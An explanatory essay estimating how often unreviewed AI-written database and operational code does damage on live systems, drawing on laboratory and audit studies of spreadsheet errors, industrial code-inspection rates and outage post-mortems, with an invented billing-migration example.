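# How often unreviewed AI-written code damages live systems, and what review does about it

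## What is being estimated, and the terms needed

AI models write a growing share of the code that runs on companies' databases, servers and accounts, and some of it runs before anyone has read it. This code sometimes does damage, such as deleting records, stopping a service or charging the wrong people. Nobody has directly counted how often this happens, so an estimate has to draw on related evidence, chiefly the errors people make in spreadsheets and companies' records of changes that went wrong, and then be checked against the first data on AI-written code. These sources measure different things, and their figures are easy to confuse.

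### One change, from request to effect

In an invented but ordinary case, a company that sells software subscriptions keeps its customer records in a database table, with one row per customer and one column per fact about them. The "plan" column contains "free" or "paid" for most customers, but it is blank for those who joined before the company had a free plan, all of whom pay. An employee in the billing department asks an AI model to replace this column with a simpler yes-or-no column showing whether each customer gets a monthly invoice.

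The model writes a database migration, a short script that changes the structure of a database and often the data in it. Its first command adds the new column and fills it with "no" for every customer. The second changes the "no" to "yes" wherever the plan is not equal to "free", and the third deletes the old column. The employee tests the script on a database of twenty made-up customers, all of whom have a plan filled in, sees the right answers, and runs it on the real table.

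The second command is wrong. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, comparing a blank with anything gives "unknown", and the command changes only rows where the comparison is true. The oldest customers, whose rows contain a blank, therefore keep their "no", and no error message appears. They get no invoice at the end of the month, and the third command has already removed the only column that distinguished them from customers on the free plan. When somebody in accounts asks six weeks later why revenue is down, the company no longer has a backup from before the change, because it keeps backups for only thirty days.

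A person reading the script might have missed the mistake too, since "not equal to free" looks like a faithful translation of the request.

### From an error to lasting damage

The error in the code existed from the moment the model wrote the second command, and on the test database it was harmless. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out a vocabulary for this. They call such a defect a fault, and a fault is dormant until some input sets it off. Here the input is a blank. At a company with no customers from before the free plan, the same line could run for years without consequence. (They keep the word "error" for a wrong state inside the running system. Spreadsheet researchers use it for the mistake itself, which is the more convenient sense for this subject.)

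An error has an effect when the code runs and produces a wrong result, in this case several hundred rows that hold "no" and should hold "yes". Avižienis and colleagues point out that many wrong values have no further effect, because the system may never use them or may overwrite them before using them. If the company had recalculated its invoice list from payment records every night, the next recalculation would have corrected the mistake.

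Whether anybody notices is a separate matter. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, a 2026 assessment of AI-generated code for construction safety, uses the term "silent failure" for code that runs without crashing but computes something other than what the user meant. Safeguards can turn some silent failures into visible errors. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* manual page, the command that forbids blanks in a column works only if the column contains none. If the script had begun by applying that command to the "plan" column, the migration would have stopped with an error, the employee would have seen it, and the customers' records would not have changed.

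Damage is an effect outside the code that someone must repair or bear, such as lost data, an outage, a wrong payment or a breach. An error can do damage before anyone notices it, and some damage is never noticed. The unsent invoices were damage from the day the company failed to send them, long before accounts asked about them. Many conspicuous failures, on the other hand, cause no damage.

Lasting damage is what remains after the repair. Avižienis and colleagues suggest grading failures that corrupt data by how far the corruption extends and how well the owner can recover from it. The billing mistake would have taken an afternoon to repair from a backup if someone had found it in the second week. By the sixth week, no backup still held the old column, and someone would have to reconstruct it from old invoices and emails, probably with gaps.

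Real changes stop at different points along this path. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, described one to Fortune (2026) that never took effect. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's own system, and it would have crashed the database if released. The next two examples are database migrations, not necessarily written by AI. Many migration commands lock a table while they run, so all other requests for it have to wait. A status notice from OpenAI describes a routine migration that locked a database and caused an outage of about ten minutes, until staff stopped the process. Someone noticed this damage, but the notice mentions none that lasted beyond the outage. Autumn's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a harder repair. The software company changed the text-sorting rules on two live customer tables, and about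 a tenth of the requests to its service failed over the next 75 minutes. Staff identified the problem within five minutes, but queries already running blocked their attempt to undo the change.

Honeycomb's *Making Room for Some Lint* describes the hardest case for anyone counting errors. An engineer at Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, wrote a database migration that changed the list of values a column could hold. Colleagues reviewed it, and it ran without trouble on several smaller databases. On the large live database, it forced a rewrite of an entire table, locked the table, and caused a large outage. The script was the same each time, so whether it contained an error depended on the size of the table. A researcher reading it line by line might well have marked it correct.

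For this reason a rate for one of these things is not a rate for the next. The expected amount of damage per change is a product:

damage per change = errors per change × share of errors that take effect × share of those effects that do damage

The two shares depend on the system around the code as much as on the code itself. They can be close to one for a command that deletes customer records and close to zero for a mistake in a report nobody opens. A study that counts mistakes in code measures the first factor, while a company's incident log approximates the whole product, minus any damage nobody noticed. The two can therefore give very different figures for the same code and both be correct.

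### The vocabulary of changes and review

A live system, which engineers call "production", is one in real use, where a change affects real data, services or money. In the billing employee's case, the customer table was live but the test database was not. Operational code is anything that acts on a live system: scripts, single commands, migrations, configuration (the settings that control how programs behave), and program changes that the company has released. An AI-written change is a change to code, configuration or data that an AI model mainly wrote, whoever asked for it.

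Programmers who work in teams usually edit a separate copy of their shared code rather than the live version. They then open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can comment on, approve or reject. Merging the pull request adds the changes to the main version, and a later release usually puts them on the live system. A revert is a later change that undoes a merged one. On GitHub, a widely used host for shared code, a revert is a new pull request that reverses the old one.

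Reverts leave a permanent trace, but they are an imperfect measure of harm. A revert restores only code, and the harm may be outside the code. Reverting the billing script, for example, would not bring back a deleted column or send a missing invoice. Teams also revert changes for reasons unrelated to harm. A study of pull requests would miss the billing incident entirely, because the employee never opened one.

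Human-written code is unreviewed if someone runs or releases it before another person has examined it. AI-written code is unreviewed only if no person has examined it by then. The rules differ because a human author has thought about each line while writing it, whereas someone who asks a model for a script may never read it. The three commands would count as reviewed if the billing employee had read them, even if that review was weak.

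Much AI-written code is run but never read, a practice known as vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as describing the intent in ordinary language and checking the result by running the code rather than reading it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) uses the term more broadly, for ways of working with more or less human review, so a "vibe-coded" program may have been reviewed. Some users could not review the code even if they wanted to. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) examines an arrangement in which business users see the model's plain-language account of what it did but never see the code.

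Records can suggest that a person reviewed a change when nobody did, for two reasons. First, the reviewer may have been an AI model, possibly the same one that wrote the code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that organisations now rely on AI agents to check code those agents wrote. Such checks may well find errors, but a change that has passed only them still counts as unreviewed, because no person has read it. Second, a colleague may have approved the change without reading it. GitHub lets a team require at least one approving review before anyone merges a change into a protected version of the code, but the record shows only that someone approved it.

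### Rates and their denominators

A base rate is how often something happens across many comparable cases. It is the sensible first guess about a new case whose details are unknown. The most relevant kind here is the base error rate, which Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, defines as the long-run average number of errors per 100 actions, where an action might be writing one formula or one line of a program.

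"Per 100 actions" does a lot of work in that definition. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one line in a hundred contains an error and that errors strike lines independently. A change of 50 lines then has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of containing at least one. A team that makes 200 such changes a month will produce about 80 with an error in them. One percent, 40 percent and 80 a month all describe the same code. (In practice errors cluster, which lowers the share of changes affected without altering the rate per line.)

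The choice of denominator matters more when AI writes the code. A model can use many lines for a simple task, which lowers the errors per line without helping the customer. It can also increase the number of changes a team makes, so that damage per month rises while damage per change stays the same. Deciding whether to let a particular change through unread requires the rate per change, and estimating total harm also requires the number of changes.

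Software companies often also track the change failure rate, the share of releases to a live system that cause a failure needing urgent repair. It includes only failures that somebody noticed and had to fix quickly, so it would probably have left out the missing invoices.

### Why anyone would start from spreadsheets

A spreadsheet formula is a small program. It computes a result from values in other cells, and recalculates when those values change. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines a program as a set of specifications that may take variable inputs and that a computing device can execute. Most people who write formulas are end-user programmers, meaning people such as accountants whose job is not programming. They far outnumber professional programmers. The paper cites a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer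 than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work.

They distinguish professional programmers from end-user programmers by purpose rather than skill. Professionals write code for others to use, while end-user programmers write it because they want the result. An expert system administrator who writes a script to keep a network running is therefore an end-user programmer. That script is operational code, as is the billing employee's migration. The habits also look alike. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of non-coders, novices and professional developers, describes vibe coding as a practice in which users judge the output mainly by running it.

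Spreadsheets are more useful here than other end-user code because researchers have counted their errors more thoroughly than those in any other code that non-specialists write quickly and use with little review. Researchers have given people tasks with known answers and counted the wrong cells, and they have checked working spreadsheets formula by formula. There is far more professional software, but its developers normally test it and have it reviewed, so the number of errors in finished programs is a poor measure of how many were there at the start. Spreadsheets mostly go without testing or review. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) observes that people can use them without any training in programming, and Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, called testing by spreadsheet developers in industry extremely rare.

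Findings about spreadsheets may not apply to AI-written code, because people wrote the spreadsheets. An AI model does not get tired or click on the wrong cell, but it may have no information about the blanks in a particular customer table. Existing tests of AI-written code can settle how the two compare.

The more serious doubt concerns what happens after the error. A person usually reads a spreadsheet before acting on it. If the billing employee had drawn up the invoice list in a spreadsheet, someone would probably have looked at the total before sending anything, and a total well below last month's would be a reason to check again. *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, by Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann, reports that some of the managers interviewed rely on this "human in the loop" to catch gross errors. Operational code acts without waiting for anyone to read its output. The migration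 changed the table as soon as it ran, with no total for anyone to check first.

The contrast between spreadsheets that people read and code that runs unread has exceptions. Grossman, Mehrotra and Özlük (2007), in *Lessons from Mission-Critical Spreadsheets*, collected spreadsheets that companies use to run their daily operations, and some operational code only prepares a draft for a person to approve. Databases can also reject a bad command, as the rule against blanks would have done, and few spreadsheets have a comparable safeguard. The number of errors per hundred formulas is still informative about hurried code in general. But the share of spreadsheet errors that caused a loss would probably be too low for code that runs unread, because human readers stopped many of the spreadsheet errors. That share has to come from the records of changes to live systems.

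## Experiments on how often people make errors when writing formulas and scripts

The damage a change does depends partly on how many errors it contains, which researchers can measure in a laboratory. They give participants a word problem with a known answer, ask them to build a spreadsheet that solves it, and compare each spreadsheet with a model solution. Panko (2000) points out in *Spreadsheet Errors* that the known answer lets researchers find every error. An auditor reading a company's spreadsheet has no such answer and cannot tell how many errors the audit missed.

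Much of this evidence comes through one researcher, Panko of the University of Hawaii, who ran several of the experiments and collected the results of many others. The counting rule also comes from Panko. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), an error counts once, in the cell where the builder made it, even if the builder copied it elsewhere or it made later cells wrong.

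### Three experiments

For *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) designed a task that required almost no business knowledge. Seventy-two business students had 45 minutes at home to calculate a bid for building a wall in either lava rock or brick. The wall was to be 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour per person, plus 20% for fringe benefits. Lava rock cost $3 per cubic foot and brick $2, and the bid had to add a 30% profit margin to the cost. The correct bids are $1,685 for lava rock and $1,373 for brick.

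Most of the students rated the task as easy, but 27 of the 72 got it wrong, making 30 errors between them. The model solution has 25 cells, so the errors come to 1.7% of the 1,800 cells in 72 copies. In eleven of the 30 errors, the student forgot that the crew had two people, which halves the cost of labour and lowers the brick bid to $998, more than a quarter below the right figure.

In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) gave business students a harder task, building a projected income statement. The model solution had 42 cells, half of them formulas. The 42 students who worked alone made errors in 5.6% of the cells, and 79% of their spreadsheets contained at least one error.

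These were students, but an earlier experiment by Brown and Gould, from 1987, used nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers. Each built three spreadsheets from written descriptions while the researchers filmed them and recorded their keystrokes. By Panko's account, 44% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors, or 63% if omissions count, and every developer made at least one error. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, break down 17 errors that Brown and Gould observed. Fifteen produced wrong numbers: eleven were formula errors, three were typing mistakes and one was a rounding error. The developers also did little planning before filling in cells. Brown and Gould reported no error rate per cell.

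### The pooled rate and the rate for professional code

Panko reports an average cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks. This figure is less precise than the decimal suggests, because studies in this field do not all count the same cells. Some count only formulas. One pair of experiments counted only formulas that linked one sheet to another, and found 7% to 17% of them wrong. *The Wall and The Ball* (2008), a later experiment, counts every cell, including text labels, because a wrong label can mislead whoever uses the result. It puts the average of the published rates at about 5%.

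The error rate can depend as much on which cells are counted as on who takes part. In the wall task, 12 of the 25 cells hold plain numbers copied from the problem, which are hard to get wrong. Dividing all 30 errors by the number of formulas alone raises the rate from 1.7% to 3.2%. Panko also based the denominator on the cells in the model solution, although most students used fewer. Counting the students' actual cells would have given a higher rate.

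The measured error rate also depends on when the researcher counts errors. For *Errors in Spreadsheet Use* (1987), Floyd and Pyun videotaped 14 experienced users entering and then modifying two spreadsheets, and recorded more than 450 errors, over 30 per person. In three experiments that Powell and colleagues describe, 11.3% to 21% of cells had an error when first entered. People correct most of these errors within seconds. Panko estimates that about 10% of formulas are wrong when people first enter them, and half that or less when they consider the spreadsheet finished.

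The second figure is the relevant one for unreviewed code, since its authors have already corrected whatever they noticed.

Figures for professional software exist for the same stage. Panko collects four large sets of industrial data, which together cover around 10,000 code inspections:

| Source of the data | Errors per 100 lines |
|---|---|
| More than 6,000 inspections (Weller, 1993) | 1.9 |
| National Software Quality Experiment (O'Neill, 1994) | 2.0 |
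| 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems (Cohen, 2006) | 3.2 |
| AT&T, 2.5 million lines over eight releases (Graden and Horsley, 1986) | 3.7 |

Programmers thought this code was finished, and colleagues found the errors when they inspected it. Inspectors miss some errors, so the true rates were higher. The rates are much lower in code that reaches customers. Panko reports that after several rounds of testing, errors remain in about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. Horner and Symons find one to two observable errors per hundred lines across four decades of studies, with little difference between types of application.

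A spreadsheet cell and a line of code are different units, so some of the agreement between 3.9% and these figures is probably luck. One reason to expect rough agreement anyway is that error rates in many kinds of work seem to depend on how much thought each step takes. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) puts the error rate at 0.2% to 0.5% for simple mechanical actions, such as typing a word, and 2% to 5% for more complex units, such as a sentence, a formula or a line of code.

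### Logic, mechanical and omission errors

Panko and Halverson sort the errors that change a result into three types. A logic error is a formula that is wrong because the builder chose the wrong method or expressed the right method incorrectly. A mechanical error is a slip such as a mistyped number or a click on the wrong cell. An omission leaves out something the problem requires.

The proportions vary a good deal between experiments. Panko and Sprague repeated the wall task in 1998. Some of the income-statement figures come from *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* (Panko and Halverson, 2001), as reported in Panko's 2016 review. The others come from a set of spreadsheets by 82 people that Panko describes.

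| Task | Logic | Mechanical | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 1996 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Wall, 1998 | 44% | 3% | 53% |
| Panko and Halverson, 2001 | 45% | 23% | 31% |
| Income statement, 82 people | 28% | 41% | 21% |

(The last row adds up to only 90% in the original.) The wall task produced so many omissions because it mentions the crew of two in one sentence and the days and hours in the next, and people left one of the numbers out of the spreadsheet. The income statement has more figures to copy and more cells to point at, so there are more chances for slips. There is no reason to expect these splits to hold for database scripts.

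The difficulty of noticing an omission does carry over. Someone rereading a wall spreadsheet finds a formula that correctly multiplies three days by eight hours. Nothing on the sheet shows that a factor of two is missing, so the reader has to go back to the problem to work out what should be there. The error in the billing migration was also an omission, since the script didn't handle customers whose plan was blank.

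Students in Allwood's 1984 study, which Panko summarises, made 327 errors while solving statistics problems. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a botched calculation, and the students caught 83% of these without prompting. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, but the students noticed none of them, so they accounted for 29% of the errors that remained at the end. Deliberate checking also seems to miss omissions, since Panko roughly estimates that the detection rate for them and for other faults in a model's overall design is close to zero.

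### From errors per step to errors per change

The earlier calculation for a change of 50 lines works for any length and any error rate. If each step, such as a formula or a line, is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, and so

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 2%, a 25-step script is entirely correct with probability 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so it has a 40% chance of containing an error. At 100 steps, the chance of an error is 87%. The table also includes rates of 0.2%, which is typical of professional code after testing, and 3.9%, the pooled rate for spreadsheets.

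| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 63% | 98% |

At a 1% error rate per cell, the formula gives a 10% chance of at least one error in ten cells and an 18% chance in twenty. Panko overstates this in the 1996 paper, writing that an error is almost certain. For short scripts, most of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the error rate per step.

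The experiments allow a check on the assumption that errors in different cells are independent. Under that assumption, an error rate of 1.7% per cell over the wall task's 25 cells would put an error in 34% of spreadsheets, and the actual share was 38%. For the income statement, a rate of 5.6% over 42 cells would put an error in 91%, but Panko and Halverson found 79%. Errors there were clustered, with some students making several and others none, as one would expect if misunderstanding depreciation, for example, caused a student to get more than one cell wrong.

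Such bunching can have a large effect. Suppose a script of 100 lines consists of 25 groups of four, and the lines in a group are always right or wrong together. If the error rate per line is still 2%, the script still has two errors on average. But the chance that it has any errors falls from 87% to 40%, because there are only 25 independent steps instead of 100. A script with errors has about five wrong lines on average.

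Different people can also make the same error, as eleven students did when they forgot the second crew member. Shared errors don't change the average error rate, but they make comparing separate answers a less reliable check. Two students who built the wall spreadsheet separately could both have reached $998 and taken the match as confirmation. An AI model that writes scripts for many companies could repeat one misreading in all of them, and asking the same model again might reproduce it.

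### Experience and stress

Practice appears to help less than most people would guess. When Panko and Sprague gave the wall task to three groups, 35% of undergraduates made an error, as did 35% of business master's students with little experience of spreadsheets at work and 24% of master's students with at least 250 hours of experience. Panko reports that the differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, four of whom made an error, and a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. The experienced group's cell error rate was 1.1%, half that of the undergraduates.

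The other comparison in this literature is hard to use because its two error rates seem inconsistent. Panko and Halverson gave their income statement to 49 master's students and report errors in 1.0% of cells and 57% of spreadsheets. If each spreadsheet had about 42 cells, a 1.0% cell error rate means an average of 0.42 errors per spreadsheet, so at most 42% of spreadsheets could have contained an error. For 57% to contain one, the cell error rate would have to be at least 1.4%.

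Research on human error in general has similar findings. Panko reproduces multipliers that Swain and Guttman published in 1983 for adjusting a normal error rate to working conditions. In the table, "skilled" means more than six months in the job.

| Conditions | Skilled | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Very low stress, any task | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum stress, step-by-step task | ×1 | ×1 |
| Optimum stress, task requiring diagnosis and decisions | ×1 | ×2 |
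| Moderately high stress, step-by-step task | ×2 | ×4 |
| Moderately high stress, task requiring diagnosis and decisions | ×5 | ×10 |

Experience at most halves the error rate, while stress can multiply it by five. An engineer writing a command to rescue a failing database has to diagnose the problem and make decisions under pressure. If that engineer normally makes errors in 2% of lines, the table implies a rate of 10% per line, and a 25-line repair script would have a 93% chance of containing an error. These are general multipliers, not measurements of coding errors, but they suggest that laboratory rates, which come from relaxed people doing an easy task, are too low for emergencies.

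### How sure the builders were

Brown and Gould's nine developers rated their confidence in their spreadsheets at an average of four out of five, or "quite confident". Such a rating is difficult to compare with an error rate, so Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked for probabilities instead.

In the first of two experiments, 35 students each built an income statement alone and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. In a later class, the experimenter showed students these results and asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had made no error, and well over half did. Another 45 students worked in groups of three. They put the chance of an error at 13%, and 27% of the groups made one. The groups' estimates were closer to the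 actual error rate mainly because the groups made fewer errors.

The second experiment tested the effect of warning students about error rates. Fifty-five students each did two tasks, the wall and a harder income statement. About half first read, in bold type, that 40% of earlier students had got the wall wrong and 80% the income statement. Before starting, the warned students put their chance of making an error at 56% on average, against 37% for the others. After finishing, the two groups lowered their estimates to 43% and 31%, apparently because finding and fixing a few errors as they worked had reassured them. The gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

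The warning may also have made the students more careful. Of the warned students, 25% (about seven people) got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% (about two people) of the others. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because the test statistic of 1.78 passes the usual 5% threshold only if one assumes in advance that a warning could not do harm. Even if the effect is real, three-quarters of the warned students still got at least one spreadsheet wrong.

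Panko also asked the students in the second experiment how likely they were to make an error in a single cell, and their answers averaged 12.5%. This is far too pessimistic. It implies a 96% chance of at least one error in the 25 cells of the wall task, and more than a 99% chance in the 42 cells of the income statement. Yet the same students put the chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet at around 50% or less. This suggests that their estimates for whole spreadsheets were so far off because, although they knew they made mistakes, they did not work out how small chances of error add up over many cells.

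These findings concern people's confidence in their own work. Someone who asks an AI model for a script has not made the small corrections that reassured these students, and might be more or less suspicious of the result than they were.

### Other end-user programs

Ko and colleagues list many programs besides spreadsheets that people write for their own use, including system administrators' scripts, scientists' simulations, email filters and home heating schedules. Several of these, like operational code, act without anyone reading their output first.

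The list records what people write and which tools they use, but not how often they make errors. Comparable error rates, measured per hundred steps on tasks with known answers, are missing here for administrators' and scientists' scripts, trigger-action rules (such as "when an invoice arrives by email, save it to this folder"), and web macros, which replay a recorded series of steps in a browser.

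Error rates for scripts and trigger-action rules have to be estimated from studies of spreadsheets and industrial code. A range of 2% to 5% per step is reasonable, since it covers both the pooled spreadsheet rate and nearly all the industrial data, and Horner and Symons found little variation between types of application. The estimate is more reliable for scripts, whose lines are much like those the industrial inspectors read, than for trigger-action rules. A rule may have only two or three steps, and the likely mistake is to overlook a situation in which it will fire, which an error rate per step does not describe well.

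### From the laboratory to working code

Powell and colleagues warn against inferring the error rate of working spreadsheets from these experiments. A working spreadsheet is typically large, takes a team a long time to develop, and is used repeatedly. In the experiments, one person builds a small spreadsheet in an hour or less, and hardly anyone uses it afterwards. They also cite the psychologist James Reason's caution that errors tend to be more artificial when the experimenter has more control over the conditions.

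People discover some errors through use, which could make real-life error rates lower than the laboratory rates, but use usually involves changes, and each change can introduce new errors. An experiment by Teo and Tan, which Powell and colleagues describe, partly tested this. Participants built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its inputs to answer "what if" questions. In the second exercise they corrected 39% of their mechanical errors and 30% of their logic and omission errors, but they introduced so many new ones that the total rose.

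Other differences suggest that the laboratory rates are too low. The participants received a complete and accurate statement of the problem, including every number they needed, whereas much of the difficulty in real work is finding out what the problem is. The billing script failed because of something the request never mentioned, and an experiment with a self-contained word problem cannot produce that kind of error.

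An experiment also can't show how much damage an error would do in practice. The students whose brick bid came to $998 lost nothing, but a builder who sent a customer the same bid might have lost money on the job.

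## Audits and interviews on errors in working spreadsheets and the losses they caused

Researchers and accounting firms have also looked for errors in spreadsheets that organisations were already using, which avoids the artificial conditions of the experiments. A few researchers have also measured how much the errors changed the results, and others have asked managers what the consequences were.

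### How many working spreadsheets contain errors

Panko pools six sets of audits and reports errors in 94% of the 85 spreadsheets they covered. Commercial auditing firms did most of these audits, which took several days per spreadsheet. The definitions in the table come mainly from Panko's earlier summary and the review by Powell and colleagues.

| Auditor | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted as an error |
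|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 1 | 100% | Anything wrong that a team of three noticed |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Results off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | "Major errors" |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | Errors that came to light on rebuilding the model |
| Butler | 7 | 86% | Errors large enough to require more tax |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | Points the auditor raised with the builder |

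In Panko's earlier summary, which included older audits, only 24% of 367 spreadsheets had errors. British tax inspectors had checked 273 of them, reporting only errors large enough to require a further tax payment, and found these in 11%. Panko attributes the low overall figure to older methods that missed most errors. The inspectors' strict definition of an error must have lowered it too, but can't fully explain it, because the same tax authority later found such errors in six of seven spreadsheets. Those seven may have been the suspicious ones, though, because its auditors stop early when a spreadsheet seems unlikely to contain a significant error.

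Powell and colleagues report that consultants who audit spreadsheets gave Panko a much lower figure in 2003, saying that about 5% have serious errors.

*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an audit that followed a written procedure so that others could repeat it. The 50 spreadsheets came from the web and from organisations such as consulting companies, a bank, a college, a state agency and an energy firm. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. They ran two programs that flag suspicious cells, studied a map of each sheet showing which formulas were copies of others, and then read every formula they had not yet checked. They found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets (94%).

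The audit found 483 separate errors. Because people copy formulas, one mistake can fill a whole row, and the 483 errors occupied 4,855 cells, or 1.8% of the 270,722 formulas. Of those cells, 2,111 were counted as errors because a number, such as a tax rate, was typed directly into the formula. A formula like that may give the right answer until the rate changes. Without these cells, the error rate is 1.0%. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) gives the audit's error rate as 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error.

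### Why one average is 5% and another about 1%

Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, give a much higher average from field audits, 5.2% of formulas, and infer that most large spreadsheets probably have dozens or even hundreds of errors. Powell and colleagues traced this average to 43 spreadsheets, 30 of which are the project-finance models that Lawrence and Lee describe, with a rate of 6.9%. The 6.9% is the share of formulas about which the auditors raised an "issue" with the builder, a term Lawrence and Lee do not define. The auditors were checking first versions, which the builders then revised six times on average.

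Powell and colleagues also object that three of the seven sources behind Panko's averages are unpublished, and that most contain little or no information on what counted as an error or the method used to find errors. They conclude that nobody can give managers a reliable error rate.

Without Lawrence and Lee's 30 models, the remaining 13 spreadsheets have an average cell error rate of about 1.3%, which is within the range from the audit of 50. Thirteen is a very small sample, but most of the gap between 5% and 1% seems to come from those 30 models. Panko's 2016 table still includes the 30 models but no longer gives a cell error rate for them.

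How errors are counted can change the result just as much. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir, 2008) reports 1,832 errors in the workbooks of one industrial firm, or 3% of the cells. These fell into only 109 classes, because people had copied the same mistakes within and between sheets. According to Powell and colleagues, only 241 of the 1,832 produced a wrong number, or 0.4% of the cells. The rest were risky constructions that could do so after a later change. The rates for the firm's three workbooks were 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%, so the average describes none of them well.

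Copying also helps explain why audits find lower error rates than laboratory experiments. A formula written once and copied down a thousand rows adds a thousand cells to the denominator. In the audit of 50, the median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 of them were not copies, depending on which program counted them. Among spreadsheets with errors, the median number of separate errors was seven. That suggests 4 to 7 errors per hundred formulas that somebody wrote, or roughly 2 to 4 without the typed-in numbers. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the result is close to the laboratory rates. For a script, in which most lines are written separately, this rate is probably a better guide than 1%.

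### Whether three hours is long enough

The auditors of the 50 spreadsheets spent an average of 3.25 hours on each, including time to record their findings. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, suggest that this may have been too little time to read the formulas properly, so the audit could well have missed errors. In their experience, a commercial inspection takes each member of a three-to-five-person team about 50 hours. Software inspectors start to miss many more errors when they read faster than 100 to 200 lines an hour.

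At that speed, 3.25 hours is enough for 325 to 650 formulas, which is more than the median number of original formulas but far fewer than the total with copies. The time was therefore probably enough for a typical spreadsheet, if the mapping program reliably showed that the copies matched. It was too short for the largest spreadsheets, which had up to 4,081 original formulas by one program's count.

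Aurigemma and Panko's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the auditors never spoke to the people who built the spreadsheets and so had little chance of noticing omissions. The results support this, since only 13 of the 483 errors (about 3%) were omissions, compared with between a fifth and more than half in the laboratory experiments. Powell and colleagues also acknowledge that, without access to the builders, they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong.

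Aurigemma and Panko also doubt that software can find the errors people actually make. Five testers checked whether two programs flagged the 97 errors that students had made in 44 spreadsheets. Out of 970 chances, the testers recorded five useful flags. Other students, reading the same spreadsheets without software, found 56% of the errors. One of the two programs was also used in the audit of 50, where its most productive feature, the map, led to 44% of the errors. Aurigemma and Panko did not test the map.

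The rate of 0.8% to 1.8% is therefore best treated as a minimum for the cells it covers.

### How far the errors changed the results

An error rate does not show how much the errors matter. The errors Hicks found shifted the spreadsheet's results by 1.2%, and one of Lukasik's two spreadsheets was off by 16%, but each figure comes from a single spreadsheet. Powell and colleagues measured the effects of errors in 25 spreadsheets, this time with the builders' help.

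Five organisations took part: two consulting companies, a large financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Five volunteers from each supplied a spreadsheet, preferably one they had built in the past year and understood well, and described its purpose and design in a questionnaire. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet separately, pooled their findings, and discussed every suspected problem with the builder to classify it as an error, a poor practice or no error. They then corrected each error and recorded the change in what they judged to be the most important number that depended on it.

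The researchers raised 381 suspected problems, and 117 of them, about three in ten, turned out to be errors. (One sentence in the preprint has 177, a misprint that Croll (2008) repeats in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* next to a table with the correct total.) This low proportion is another reason to distrust audits that count issues. If the same proportion of Lawrence and Lee's issues had been errors, their 6.9% would fall to about 2%. But the builders helped judge their own work and may have explained away some real errors.

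Correcting 47 of the 117 errors changed nothing. Often a formula referred to a wrong cell that happened to contain the same value as the right one. Such an error is dormant, like the billing script's mistake on the test database, and takes effect once the two values differ.

The other 70 errors changed a number. In four cases the original value was zero, so a percentage change has no meaning. Forty-seven of the remaining 66 errors changed the number by less than 10%, and four changed it by more than 100%. Twelve of the 70 errors affected figures that were themselves percentages. Thirty-four of the other 58 made a difference of $10,000 or more, and the largest was $110.5 million. In another spreadsheet, no error changed a number by more than 16%, but one still made a difference of $74 million.

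These amounts are changes in cell values, and the study did not track what anyone did with the wrong figures. The builders thought few of the errors made their spreadsheets useless. Some had known a formula "wasn't quite right" and left it because the answer was correct or close enough.

This attitude may explain why so many of the errors were harmless. Powell and colleagues suggest that builders watch for mistakes in the results they care about and correct them, so the errors that survive are mostly unimportant. If so, more than 70 in 117 errors would be harmful in code that nobody has used yet.

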